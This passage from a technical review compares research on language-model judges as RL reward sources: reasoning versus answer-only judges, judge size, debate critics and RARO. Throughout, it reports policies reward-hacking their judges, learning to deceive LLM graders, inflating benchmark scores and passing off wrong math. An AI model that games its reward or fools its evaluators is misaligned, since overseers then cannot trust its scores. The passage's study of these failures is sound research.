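The answer-only judge with rubrics had the highest agreement of the six judges but failed in policy training. The distilled 4-billion-parameter judge worked, although its agreement was lower than that of both answer-only judges in the table and less than a point above that of the same model trained by GRPO alone, which also failed.

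*R-Align* reports a similar mismatch between two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that have comparable accuracy on preference benchmarks. Each was used to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, and the training rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on an average of general, science, coding and instruction-following tests, while the policy trained with the larger judge, the 32-billion-parameter RRM-32B, collapsed.

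Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment on a smaller scale with pairwise judges of 8 billion parameters. The reasoning judge matched the gold judge's preference on 94.8% of held-out pairs, compared with 90.0% for the answer-only judge. In GRPO training, the reward for each response was its average win rate against the other seven in its group. As with pointwise scores, the policy trained with the reasoning judge received high gold ratings, while the one trained with the answer-only judge showed severe reward hacking. The team didn't go further because training took about six times as long as with a pointwise judge.

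### What the high scores were worth

The Llama policies trained with reasoning judges also scored well with a different judge, but Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that the policies had earned these scores by learning to deceive language-model judges. On Arena-Hard v2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a fixed baseline. The policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.6% on creative writing and 39.1% on hard prompts, while the one trained with the pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% and 86.2%. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2% on creative writing. The policies' scores are much higher than would be expected of a model with 8 billion parameters.

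Policies trained with the distilled reasoning judges scored well with the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, while those trained with answer-only judges did not. By that standard, the reasoning judges resisted hacking. But the gold judge was wrong about the policies trained with reasoning judges, so the experiment doesn't show that those policies are more useful.

Liu and colleagues conclude from the distillation result that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential, and suggest that supervising the process matters more than supervising the outcome. They may be right, but a judge that learns to imitate the gold judge's reasoning could also pick up its weaknesses. A policy that learns to exploit those weaknesses would then score higher with the gold judge too. A judge trained only on verdicts would have different weaknesses, so the tricks that work on it wouldn't work on the gold judge, and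 the gold score would fall. Both explanations fit the table above. To separate them, someone would need to rate the policies by a standard they can't exploit, preferably human ratings.

One control shows that reasoning alone wasn't enough. Liu and colleagues trained policies using the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 as a reasoning judge, without fine-tuning it. The policies' scores from this judge rose quickly, but their scores from the gold judge showed only limited improvement.

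### Forty words of reasoning or a thousand

Liu and colleagues also tested reasoning depth by varying how long the judges reasoned. They fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judges on reasoning the gold judge wrote at each of its three effort settings. These judges averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning, and their agreement with the gold judge at full effort was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3. Each increase in effort made the reasoning nearly five times as long, but the second raised agreement by about half as much as the first.

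Policies trained with the 43-token judge reached high training scores fastest, so a developer looking only at those scores would have picked that judge. But these policies also showed the worst reward hacking. The 200-token judge produced stronger policies, especially from Qwen2.5, though on average they were weaker than those trained with the 982-token judge.

This is the best evidence so far that a judge's reasoning length affects the policy it trains, and it is consistent with RM-R1's sweep. But the three judges differ in more than length. For the two shorter settings, the team kept only examples where the gold judge gave the same score as it did at full effort. This removed bad labels, but it left the 43-token judge with 125,000 examples, while the others had about 165,000. The missing examples were those where brief reasoning led to a different score, so that judge had little practice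 with responses that need more thought. The reasoning it imitated may also have been worse, not just shorter. The longest reasoner was also the most faithful copy of the gold judge, so the worry about inherited blind spots applies most to it.

A cleaner test would be to cut the 982-token judge's reasoning short at 43 or 200 tokens, or to train all three judges on the same examples.

### A gold judge that answers at once

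Raychev and colleagues studied short stories from LitBench, which pairs stories posted on Reddit in reply to the same prompt and treats the one with more votes as better. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 of these pairs to make the gold judge. It outputs A or B with no reasoning, because a reasoning model would have been too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs.

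The gold judge then relabeled about 22,000 other pairs, and smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were trained on these labels. The answer-only judges learned to imitate the labels. The reasoning judges were trained with GRPO, the best method in the story trial described earlier, and were rewarded for reaching the right verdict.

Correct judgements earned a double reward if the judge was usually right with the two stories in either order. The idea was to discourage position bias, but it had no effect. Within a GRPO group, every correct judgement had its reward multiplied by the same number $c$, either 1 or 2, so

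$$\frac{c\,a_i - \mathrm{mean}(c\,a)}{\mathrm{std}(c\,a)} = \frac{a_i - \mathrm{mean}(a)}{\mathrm{std}(a)},$$

where $a_i$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The bonus cancels. Raychev and colleagues point this out themselves, and it's a good warning for anyone designing rewards for a judge: a bonus only matters in GRPO if some correct judgements in the group get it and others don't.

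On the static test, the reasoning judges beat the answer-only judges at every size. A majority vote over 5 or 16 judgements improved results slightly more, but the researchers used a single judgement per comparison in policy training to save computation.

The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained with online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the pair was dropped if the verdicts canceled out. Position bias therefore removes training pairs, which is better than mislabeling them, but two judges may then train their policies on different sets of stories.

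Every ten steps, the gold judge compared stories from the current policy with others, and the researchers turned its verdicts into Elo ratings like those in chess. A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of about 64%, and a 300-point lead means about 85%. Ratings can be compared only within one set of contestants, which the paper calls an arena.

### Seven settings out of eight

The researchers matched the two kinds of judge in eight settings. The gaps below are the answer-only run's rating minus the reasoning run's, first at each run's highest point and then averaged over its five best snapshots:

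| Policy | Judge | Gap at the peak (95% interval) | Gap over the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | −19 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 (43 to 176) | +94 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 (−32 to 104) | +24 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 (104 to 239) | +159 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 (49 to 241) | +141 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 (−67 to 143) | +25 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 (128 to 488) | +193 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 (158 to 573) | +243 |

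The answer-only judge produced the higher peak in seven settings, and in five of them the interval for its lead is entirely above zero. The lead at the peak averaged 126 points, equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three. The exception was the smallest policy, where the reasoning judge's run peaked at 1048 and the answer-only judge's at 1013.

The intervals come from resampling the stored comparisons between stories. Each setting has only one training run per judge, so the intervals don't measure how much the result would change if someone trained the same policy again. The calculation also assumes that the comparisons are independent, but those that share a prompt or a story aren't. The results still go in the same direction in seven of the eight settings, which is fairly persuasive, though it is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would give because the settings share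 several judges.

Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, dropping an average of 130 points from peak to final snapshot, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges. The clearest case was reward hacking in a separate arena, where the policy and the judge both had 4 billion parameters. Between steps 320 and 460, the reasoning judge's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972, while the gold judge's rating fell from 803 to 502.

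The same arena includes policies trained with untuned judges. Fine-tuning the judges raised the policies' peak score in both formats, from 476 to 961 for answer-only judges and from 542 to 803 for reasoning judges. The reasoning judge therefore produced the stronger policy only before fine-tuning. At step 460, the policy trained with the untuned reasoning judge scored higher than the one trained with the tuned reasoning judge, 542 to 501. But it had trailed 414 to 577 ten steps earlier, so I wouldn't rely much on the comparison at step 460.

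### An earlier checkpoint taught better

Static accuracy failed as a guide even within a single judge's training. Raychev and colleagues saved the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at seven points during GRPO and trained a policy with each version:

| GRPO steps | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static accuracy | 59.7% | 61.5% | 64.5% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

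The version from step 250 produced a better policy than the version from step 300, although it was 3 points less accurate. These runs used 40,000 prompts, compared with about 90,000 in the main runs, and there was again one run per judge, so the ranking of two neighboring versions could be luck.

Late training could still plausibly do some harm. The judge learns from stories that people wrote, then has to compare stories from a policy that is changing to raise the reward it gives. The last few points of accuracy may come from details of the human stories that don't carry over. Raychev and colleagues also hypothesize that, because GRPO rewards only the verdict, a judge can learn reasoning that supports the right label on familiar stories but fails on new ones. If they're right about checkpoints, the result also matters for Liu and colleagues, who chose their judges' checkpoints by performance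 on a static validation set.

There is a mathematical reason why an error rate can't settle the matter. Let $\Delta$ be how much more the policy favors the better story over the worse one, relative to the starting model, on a log scale. With the right label, DPO's loss for the pair is $\ell_+ = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. With the labels swapped, it is $\ell_- = -\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The two push the policy's weights $\theta$ in different directions, and the difference is

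$$\nabla_\theta \ell_- - \nabla_\theta \ell_+ = \beta\,\nabla_\theta \Delta.$$

The size of $\nabla_\theta\Delta$ varies from pair to pair, and a wrong label does more damage on pairs where this gradient is larger, so two judges can make the same number of mistakes and train very different policies. Raychev and colleagues didn't have the data to measure this effect for their own judges.

The constant $\beta$ controls how closely DPO keeps the policy to its starting model. In a separate sweep with an answer-only judge, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002, which loosens this constraint, raised the best gold rating from under 400 to over 1,100. The KL penalty in Liu and colleagues' experiment didn't prevent hacking, so neither experiment supports relying on such a constraint to make up for a bad judge.

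### Larger judges and larger policies

For a policy with 4 billion parameters, larger answer-only judges gave better results, even beyond the policy's own size. The average of the five best ratings was 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1513 with 8 billion and 1630 with 14 billion. Reasoning judges of the same sizes gave averages of about 1326, 1488 and 1437, so the 14-billion-parameter judge did slightly worse than the one with 8 billion.

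With the judge fixed at 4 billion parameters, larger policies got higher ratings from answer-only judges throughout training, but with reasoning judges they peaked sooner. The two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. We'd expect this if stronger policies find a judge's weaknesses faster, which is the question behind Wang's pairings of policies and judges. However, we can't tell from the ratings alone why the policies declined.

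The better way to split a fixed number of parameters between policy and judge depended on the judging format. With answer-only judging, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge reached a rating of 1645, and swapping the sizes lowered it to 1513. With reasoning judges, the same swap raised the rating from 1402 to 1488. Neither comparison holds computation constant, since a reasoning judge writes much more text than an answer-only judge of the same size.

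Raychev and colleagues summarize the sizes with a fitted formula. For answer-only judges, each doubling of the policy adds 176 points to the average of the five best ratings, and each doubling of the judge adds 136. For reasoning judges the figures are 119 and 116. Starting from the observed 1467 for a policy and an answer-only judge of 4 billion parameters each, the prediction for a policy with $P$ billion and a judge with $J$ billion is

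$$1467 + 176\,\log_2\frac{P}{4} + 136\,\log_2\frac{J}{4}.$$

| Policy | Judge | Calculation | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4B | 1467 + 176 | 1643 | 1645 |
| 4B | 8B | 1467 + 136 | 1603 | 1513 |
| 4B | 14B | 1467 + 1.81 × 136 | 1713 | 1630 |

The prediction for the larger policy is almost exact, but the predictions for larger judges are 80 to 90 points too high. Some of that error comes from the starting point, because a fitted line doesn't have to pass through any particular observation and typically misses by about 50 points here. But increasing the judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters actually added 163 points, or about 90 per doubling, so the benefit of a bigger judge seems to shrink at the upper end.

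The formula explains 95% of the variation in the ratings, but it has six adjustable parameters fitted to only 16 runs, and nobody has tested it on other runs. The policy slope also reflects more than the effect of training, because a larger policy probably writes better stories to begin with and would keep some of that advantage under any judge.

### A second opinion on the stories

All these ratings depend on one gold judge, so Raychev and colleagues used another model, Qwen3-235B, to compare stories from the policies' best snapshots. For 4-billion-parameter policies, it chose the answer-only policy's story on 17 of 40 prompts with 4-billion-parameter judges and on 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter judges. Overall, it chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 63.1%.

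The researchers call this inconclusive, and it doesn't settle which policy writes better, but it is more informative about the size of the gap. The gold judge's ratings put the answer-only policies 135 and 269 points ahead in these two settings, which would mean winning about 68% and 82% of comparisons, or roughly 60 out of 80 overall. The second judge's total and the top of its interval are both well below that. Apparently much of the answer-only advantage is specific to this gold judge.

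The second judge is hardly independent either, since it comes from the same Qwen3 family as the gold judge and the policies. It answered without reasoning and compared each pair in only one order. Unlike the gold judge, it had explicit criteria, including originality and coherence.

When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the answer-only judge, at its peak, began 94% of its stories with the same line. The gold judge compared two stories at a time, so it could not detect this lack of originality. The policies trained with reasoning judges also converged on a style, but they repeated fewer lines in that setting.

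### Why the results might differ

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gold judge | gpt-oss-120b, reasons first | Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, answers at once |
| Source of the gold judge's preferences | The model's own judgement, guided by a prompt | Reddit votes |
| Domain | General prompts | Creative writing |
| Training of the reasoning judges | Distillation from the gold judge, then GRPO | GRPO only |
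| Training of the answer-only judges | Imitation of gold scores | Imitation of gold verdicts |
| Judge's output | Mostly a score from 0 to 9 | Choice between two stories |
| Policy training | GRPO | Online DPO |
| Length | Up to 1,200 steps, with a rapid rise after about 700 | About 460 steps |
| Better-rated policies | From distilled reasoning judges | Usually from answer-only judges |

**The reasoning judges had different training.** Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without distillation, but policies hacked those judges much as they hacked the answer-only ones. Raychev and colleagues used essentially the same method. Both experiments therefore indicate that a reasoning judge trained only on verdicts can be poor at training policies, even when its static accuracy is good. Raychev and colleagues couldn't have distilled reasoning from their gold judge, because it writes none. They did try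 distilling it from an ordinary Qwen3-32B, but this worked much less well than GRPO, and they didn't use it in the main comparison.

This explains why their reasoning judges did badly, but not why their answer-only judges did fairly well while every answer-only judge that Liu and colleagues tested failed.

**The runs had different lengths.** Perhaps the answer-only judges would have failed too if training had continued. The longer experiment also used larger steps. Raychev and colleagues' policies wrote 384 stories per step, or about 177,000 in total. Liu and colleagues used batches of 1,024, so even if that number counts single responses, their policies had written over 700,000 by step 700. The shorter experiment ended too early to show effects that appeared late in Liu and colleagues' training.

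**Each gold judge, one that reasons and one that answers at once, favored policies trained by judges of its own kind.** With only two experiments, this could be a coincidence, but small judges that share a gold judge's format may also share its mistakes, which would let a policy exploit both at once. Raychev and colleagues similarly suggest that on unfamiliar stories, fine-tuned judges may fall back on the preferences of the models they started from, which would make an answer-only judge and an answer-only gold judge agree for the wrong reasons. They propose checking whether the gold judge's preferences move closer to those of its untuned parent model on stories from late in training.

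An even simpler check, which needs no new training, would be for each team to have the other's gold judge rate its saved responses. If the ranking of the policies flipped, the gold judge's format would be the likely cause.

The domain and the algorithm are weaker explanations. Reasoning may help less with stories, where there is often no error to find, but the reasoning judges were more accurate on the static story test. Pairwise comparison can't be the full explanation, because Liu and colleagues got their usual result with pairwise judges. But they trained those policies with GRPO, and neither team tried both algorithms.

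### What neither experiment isolates

Both teams changed the judge's training along with its format. Their answer-only judges were trained only to imitate labels, while their reasoning judges all went through GRPO. Neither team trained an answer-only judge by GRPO on the same rewards, and RM-R1's comparison also lacked one. Until someone tests such a judge, a difference between the two kinds could come from the reasoning, the training method or both.

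Neither experiment tested a reasoning judge with a prompt-specific rubric. Liu and colleagues gave rubrics only to an answer-only judge, and Raychev and colleagues gave their judges only one criterion, which story better fulfilled the instruction. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) comes closer to this. It varies the judging method while training small policies with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of criteria. It also records how often all eight responses in a group receive the same reward, which would show whether a judge fails because it is wrong or because it can't tell the responses apart.

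The policies in both experiments answered directly, without reasoning at length; Raychev and colleagues ran Qwen3 with its reasoning switched off. If a judge only had to reason as long as its policy, an answer-only judge should have been enough for all of them. Raychev and colleagues' results are compatible with that, while Liu and colleagues' results are evidence against it, to the extent that their gold judge can be trusted. Neither experiment tested the more pressing case of whether a judge needs to write more when its policy writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before responding.

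## Judges weaker than, equal to or stronger than the policy

Liu et al. and Raychev et al. both found that larger judges generally trained better policies. But a larger judge is usually both more capable and further ahead of the policy it judges. To separate the effects of the judge's capability and its advantage over the policy, researchers have to test several policies as well as several judges.

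*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), as Wang recounts, found less overoptimization with larger reward models. It also compared two policies and found that one with 6 billion parameters overoptimized about as much as one with 1.2 billion. This is evidence against the idea that the capability gap between judge and policy matters, but Gao and colleagues noted that it contradicted other, internal findings. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), whom Wang also cites, found that more capable agents can exploit a faulty reward more, sometimes after a sudden change in behavior. A comparison of two policies could easily miss such a threshold.

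### Two policies and eight judges

Wang trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. After learning from 2,000 worked solutions, the policies solved 33% and 61% of 200 test problems, respectively. They then trained with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, using rewards from judges that stayed fixed and wrote no reasoning. Seven of the eight judges were at least as large as the policies they scored. Each judge saw a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and was asked whether the solution's final answer was correct. The reward depended on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No".

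To measure hacking, Wang first found the score above which each judge accepted 80% of the correct solutions before training. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong solutions that also score above it. This rate was already between 16% and 56% at the start, so Wang counts only the increase, as a share of the largest possible increase:

$$h = \frac{\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_0}{1 - \mathrm{FPR}_0}.$$

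For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge at first accepted 22% of the larger policy's wrong solutions and later accepted 54%, so $h = 0.32/0.78 \approx 0.41$. The table gives the step at which this fooled fraction reached 0.3, its average over steps 101 to 150, and the judge's AUC before training, for all 12 pairings:

| Judge | 0.5B policy: AUC | Step | Late level | 1.5B policy: AUC | Step | Late level |
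|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 14.0 | 0.98 | 0.677 | 17.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 17.4 | 0.82 | 0.808 | 22.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 49.4 | 0.37 | 0.873 | 44.8 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3B | 0.762 | 18.7 | 0.83 | 0.697 | 34.4 | 0.80 |
| Llama 8B | 0.842 | 23.0 | 0.67 | | | |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 12.9 | 0.99 | | | |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 17.2 | 0.85 | | | |
| Qwen3 0.6B | | | | 0.702 | 18.0 | 0.98 |

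Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less, though the OLMo-2 difference could be chance. Size alone doesn't determine how much hacking occurs, because the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. Their AUCs do rank them correctly by how much hacking occurred.

Across the 12 pairings, the late level correlated at −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) but only −0.30 with the gap between judge and policy (−0.80 to 0.34). For the step at which hacking set in, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.15, and both could be due to chance. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two accounts formally, and because the pairings share judges and policies, the intervals understate the uncertainty.

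### Did the lead protect the judge?

Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test whether a larger lead over the policy protects a judge from hacking. In the first, the 3-billion-parameter judge had a lead of 2.40 over the small policy, and the 7-billion-parameter judge had a lead of 1.49 over the larger policy. If a larger lead were protective, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have taken at least as long to be hacked. Instead, its fooled fraction reached 0.3 at step 17, compared with step 45 for the 7-billion-parameter judge, and later settled at about twice the other judge's level. In the second comparison, the Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters had a lead of 1.76 over the small policy, and the one with 3 billion had a lead of 0.99 over the larger policy. Hacking again began earlier for the judge with the larger lead, at step 14 compared with step 22.5.

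These comparisons change the judge and the policy together, but each row of the table keeps the judge the same while the policy changes. By Wang's formula, replacing the small policy with the larger one reduces each judge's lead by about 1.3 to 1.5, which is more than the difference in lead between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 judges with either policy. Yet the larger policy took longer to hack three of the four judges and did less damage, and with the fourth there was little difference. If a judge's lead determined how soon it was hacked, the larger policy should have hacked all four much sooner.

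One result points the other way. Wang's main planned threshold was a fooled fraction of 0.5, and with the 7-billion-parameter judge the larger policy reached it in about 90 steps, against an estimated 192 for the small one. Under the planned rule, this counted as an effect of the policy. Wang doesn't rely on it, because 0.5 is just above the level where hacking of that judge leveled off, so a small fluctuation can decide when a run crosses the threshold. That seems reasonable. At 0.3, a secondary threshold that Wang had set in advance for this comparison, the policies showed no clear difference. Wang added the 0.3 threshold only later for the two comparisons between different judges, but their results agree in direction at both thresholds.

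Both policies were also weak at math by current standards. The experiment is decent evidence that when a judge is already stronger than the policy, its ability matters more than the size of its lead. It can't show what happens when a policy can make errors the judge can't understand.

### More accepted solutions, but no better at math

Training with these judges hardly improved the policies' math. No pairing raised average test accuracy by more than 3.7 points at any stage, measured on the policy's most probable answer. When the small policy trained with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate for its test answers rose from 57% to 91%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With the weakest OLMo-2 judge, accuracy fell to 2%.

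Wang also repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges were at least partly responsible for its failure to improve in the earlier training. The small policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so the training recipe may have been too weak for that policy.

A developer watching accuracy on the training samples could have missed the problem. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy's accuracy on test problems rose by 23 points in 50 steps when its answers were sampled randomly, but by only 3.5 points when it always wrote its most probable answer, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The policy had mostly learned to give the answer it already favored more consistently.

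Wang used Claude models to run the experiments and to classify the first error in 220 solutions that had fooled a judge:

| First error | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Wrong setup, such as a missing step or the wrong operation | 127 |
| Arithmetic slip | 54 |
| Misread quantity | 28 |
| Correct or disputable answer that counted as wrong | 9 |
| Other | 2 |

Almost all of these were ordinary, fluent solutions with a mistake in them. In one that fooled the 7-billion-parameter judge, every step was right except the last sum, which gave 31 for 5 + 8 + 28. Arithmetic slips were about as common with the strongest Qwen2.5 judge (9 of 40) as with the weakest (10 of 40). This fits the account of judging in one pass, in which the judge can recognize a solution that looks right without redoing the sums.

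Wang's judges were not trained to judge, and high accuracy may protect less against hacking when judges are trained. Wang reports that Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that policies still hack math verifiers with higher accuracy, especially fine-tuned ones. The accurate answer-only judges that failed for Liu and colleagues were also fine-tuned.

### The one judge smaller than its policy

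The Qwen3 judge with 0.6 billion parameters was the only judge smaller than its policy, which had 1.5 billion. But it solved nearly as many problems as the policy, so it was not much weaker. Its AUC was slightly higher than that of the Qwen2.5 judge with 1.5 billion parameters. The smaller judge's lead over the policy, calculated with the gap formula, was about 0.41, compared with 0.29 for the larger judge.

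The two judges performed about the same. Hacking began at steps 18 and 17, and nearly every wrong solution eventually fooled both. The larger judge's late hacking level was already 0.97, so the smaller judge could hardly have done worse. Wang had stated before the run that its results couldn't show which of the two accounts was right.

The smaller judge also came from a newer family and used a different prompt format. AUC looks less reliable as a guide, too, because the Llama judge with 3 billion parameters had nearly the same AUC as the smaller judge, but its fooled fraction took almost twice as long to reach 0.3 and settled at 0.80 instead of 0.98. The Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters would have been a cleaner choice of small judge because it comes from the policy's own family. Wang tried it first but never used it to train a policy, because its AUC of 0.581 was below the preset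 minimum of 0.60.

### When the policy overtakes a frozen judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied a policy that overtakes its judge during training. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a language model supplies the reward.) They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style math problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve 67% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it. The judge evaluated each solution eight separate times, and the reward was the share of those times it accepted the solution.

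Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. They use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = (t - f)\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{a(1-a)}}.$$

Here $t$ is the share of right solutions that the judge accepts, $f$ is the share of wrong ones it accepts, $p$ is the share of all solutions that are right, and $a$ is the share of all solutions it accepts. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 69 of the 70 right ones and 28 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 71%, but its MCC is only 0.14, because it accepts almost every solution.

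The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. A policy trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its chain of thought and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, and reward hacking began sooner.

The paper describes reward hacking as a problem that gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. But weakening a judge both lowers its ability and widens its gap to the policy, so either change could explain the result. Separating the two explanations would have required a second policy of different ability.

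Their remedy keeps the same judge but uses the policy to help it. The policy also acts as a critic, writing a short critique of each solution for the judge. If a share $r$ of the verdicts accepts the solution, the solver's reward is $r$ and the critic's is $1-r$. With this form of debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, about 45% of the way from the peak without debate to the peak reached with correct answers, and declined much less afterwards. With the weakened judge, adding a rebuttal from the solver raised accuracy nearly to the level of the standard judge with a critique alone.

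Some of the stability may come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training is a harder explanation to support for the higher peak, though that comparison includes only three ordinary runs and four debate runs. In debate, the critic can hack the judge too. Without a word limit, it soon won almost every time by exploiting the judge, so the main experiments limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words.

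A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues casts some doubt on the view that a shallow judge can manage if the policy shows its steps. They asked the policy to write short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time, but accuracy peaked lower and fell faster than without the numbering. They suspect that the format interfered with the policy's reasoning. The judge also had to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning, so after finding a bad step it might still have to solve the problem itself to check whether the answer was right anyway.

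### Training a critic alongside the policy

A frozen judge can't learn from the solutions that fool it. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that frozen critics did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic has to train with the solver. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai and colleagues go further and train the source of the reward itself, using a method they call RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization).

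RARO starts from questions with expert answers but no expert reasoning. Ideally, training would make the expert answers as probable as possible, but computing that probability means adding up every chain of reasoning that could lead to each answer. RARO instead learns a reward $r_\phi(a, q)$ for answer $a$ to question $q$, with an update in the direction

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a,q)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a,q)\big]\Big).$$

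This raises the reward for expert answers and lowers it for the policy's answers. If the policy answers exactly as the experts do, the two terms cancel. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting point.

In practice the reward comes from the critic, which reasons about each pair of answers before it picks one as the expert's or calls a tie. On DeepMath, the rewards were:

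| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Takes the policy's answer for the expert's | 0 | 1 |

Guessing gives a critic an average reward of 0.5, so it should call a tie unless it is more than 55% sure of its choice. After about 150 steps, the critic called a tie in roughly 70% of comparisons.

RARO did better than the other methods that learn without a verifier, meaning a program that checks answers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

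| Task and model size | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

GPT-5 preferred the 7-billion-parameter policy's poem to the human one 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the best alternative. After training, the critic also raised the largest model's DeepMath score to 68.4% by choosing among 16 answers in a knockout tournament.

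None of this tests whether the critic must be at least as capable as the policy. Cai and colleagues expected that it must, because their questions are difficult and benefit from reasoning, so telling expert answers from the policy's should also take reasoning ability. But one model plays both roles in every main experiment, so the critic and policy are equal even when the model is larger. Using separate models for the two roles didn't make one stronger than the other, and the drop in accuracy from 41.3% to 39.4% was within measurement error. A test would pair a large policy with a small critic, and a small policy with a large critic.

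The expert answer also lowers the ability the critic needs. When the policy solves a DeepMath problem, its final answer matches the expert's, and the critic can check this without doing the math. It has to do the math only when the answers differ. An ordinary judge has no expert answer to compare against, so its task is harder, and a weak critic's success wouldn't show that a weak judge is enough.

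Training the critic continuously isn't enough either. Half of the critic's comparisons use policy answers from earlier in training. When Cai and colleagues removed these, the policy cycled through answers that had already fooled the critic. The critic eventually judged every comparison a tie, and accuracy fell to 35.4%. In poetry, the rewards oscillated even with the old answers included.

The critic's preferences can also differ greatly from one stage of training to another, and Cai and colleagues say it's hard to extract a compact, stable rubric from its explanations. RARO adds a modest 15% to 32% to the time per step, but it also needs more steps than training with a verifier.

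### When the policy reasons too

Kenton and colleagues trained a policy that reasoned privately before it answered, unlike the policies that Liu and colleagues trained. They weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, while the policy kept its own and the judge's weights stayed the same. The policy hacked the weakened judge faster, which is therefore evidence that the judge's reasoning matters when the policy reasons at length.

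The experiment doesn't show how much reasoning the judge needs. The researchers removed the judge's chain of thought and shortened its reply at the same time, so that it would be unlikely to solve the problems by itself, and they tested no setting in between. The judge also checked only the finished solution, not the policy's private reasoning.

A frozen judge can also reason less as training proceeds. In the runs without a critic, the standard judge's visible replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as the policy changed, and its checks became more superficial. Even with a generous token limit, developers should record how many tokens the judge uses.

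The RARO policies also reasoned before answering, with a budget of 2,048 tokens. When Cai and colleagues removed the critic's reasoning, the critic called every comparison a tie, so the policy had nothing to learn from. Accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.9%, about the same as when the policy simply imitated the expert answers. Kenton and colleagues' judge failed differently, by accepting wrong answers.

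*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the benefit of reasoning varies by task. Qwen3-14B estimated how close an agent was to its goal, with and without reasoning first. On simulated science experiments, reasoning cut the error from 0.542 to 0.371, equivalent to raising the correlation with true progress from about 0.41 to 0.72. On household tasks, the error fell only from 0.395 to 0.370. No policy trained on these estimates, so the results don't show how accurate either version would remain when judging a policy trained to raise its estimates.

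## Using the judge in reinforcement learning

Once the rubrics and the judge are ready, training is a loop that repeats a few hundred times. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a fairly standard version, with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and GPT-4o mini as the judge:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. The judge checks each response against the prompt's rubric.
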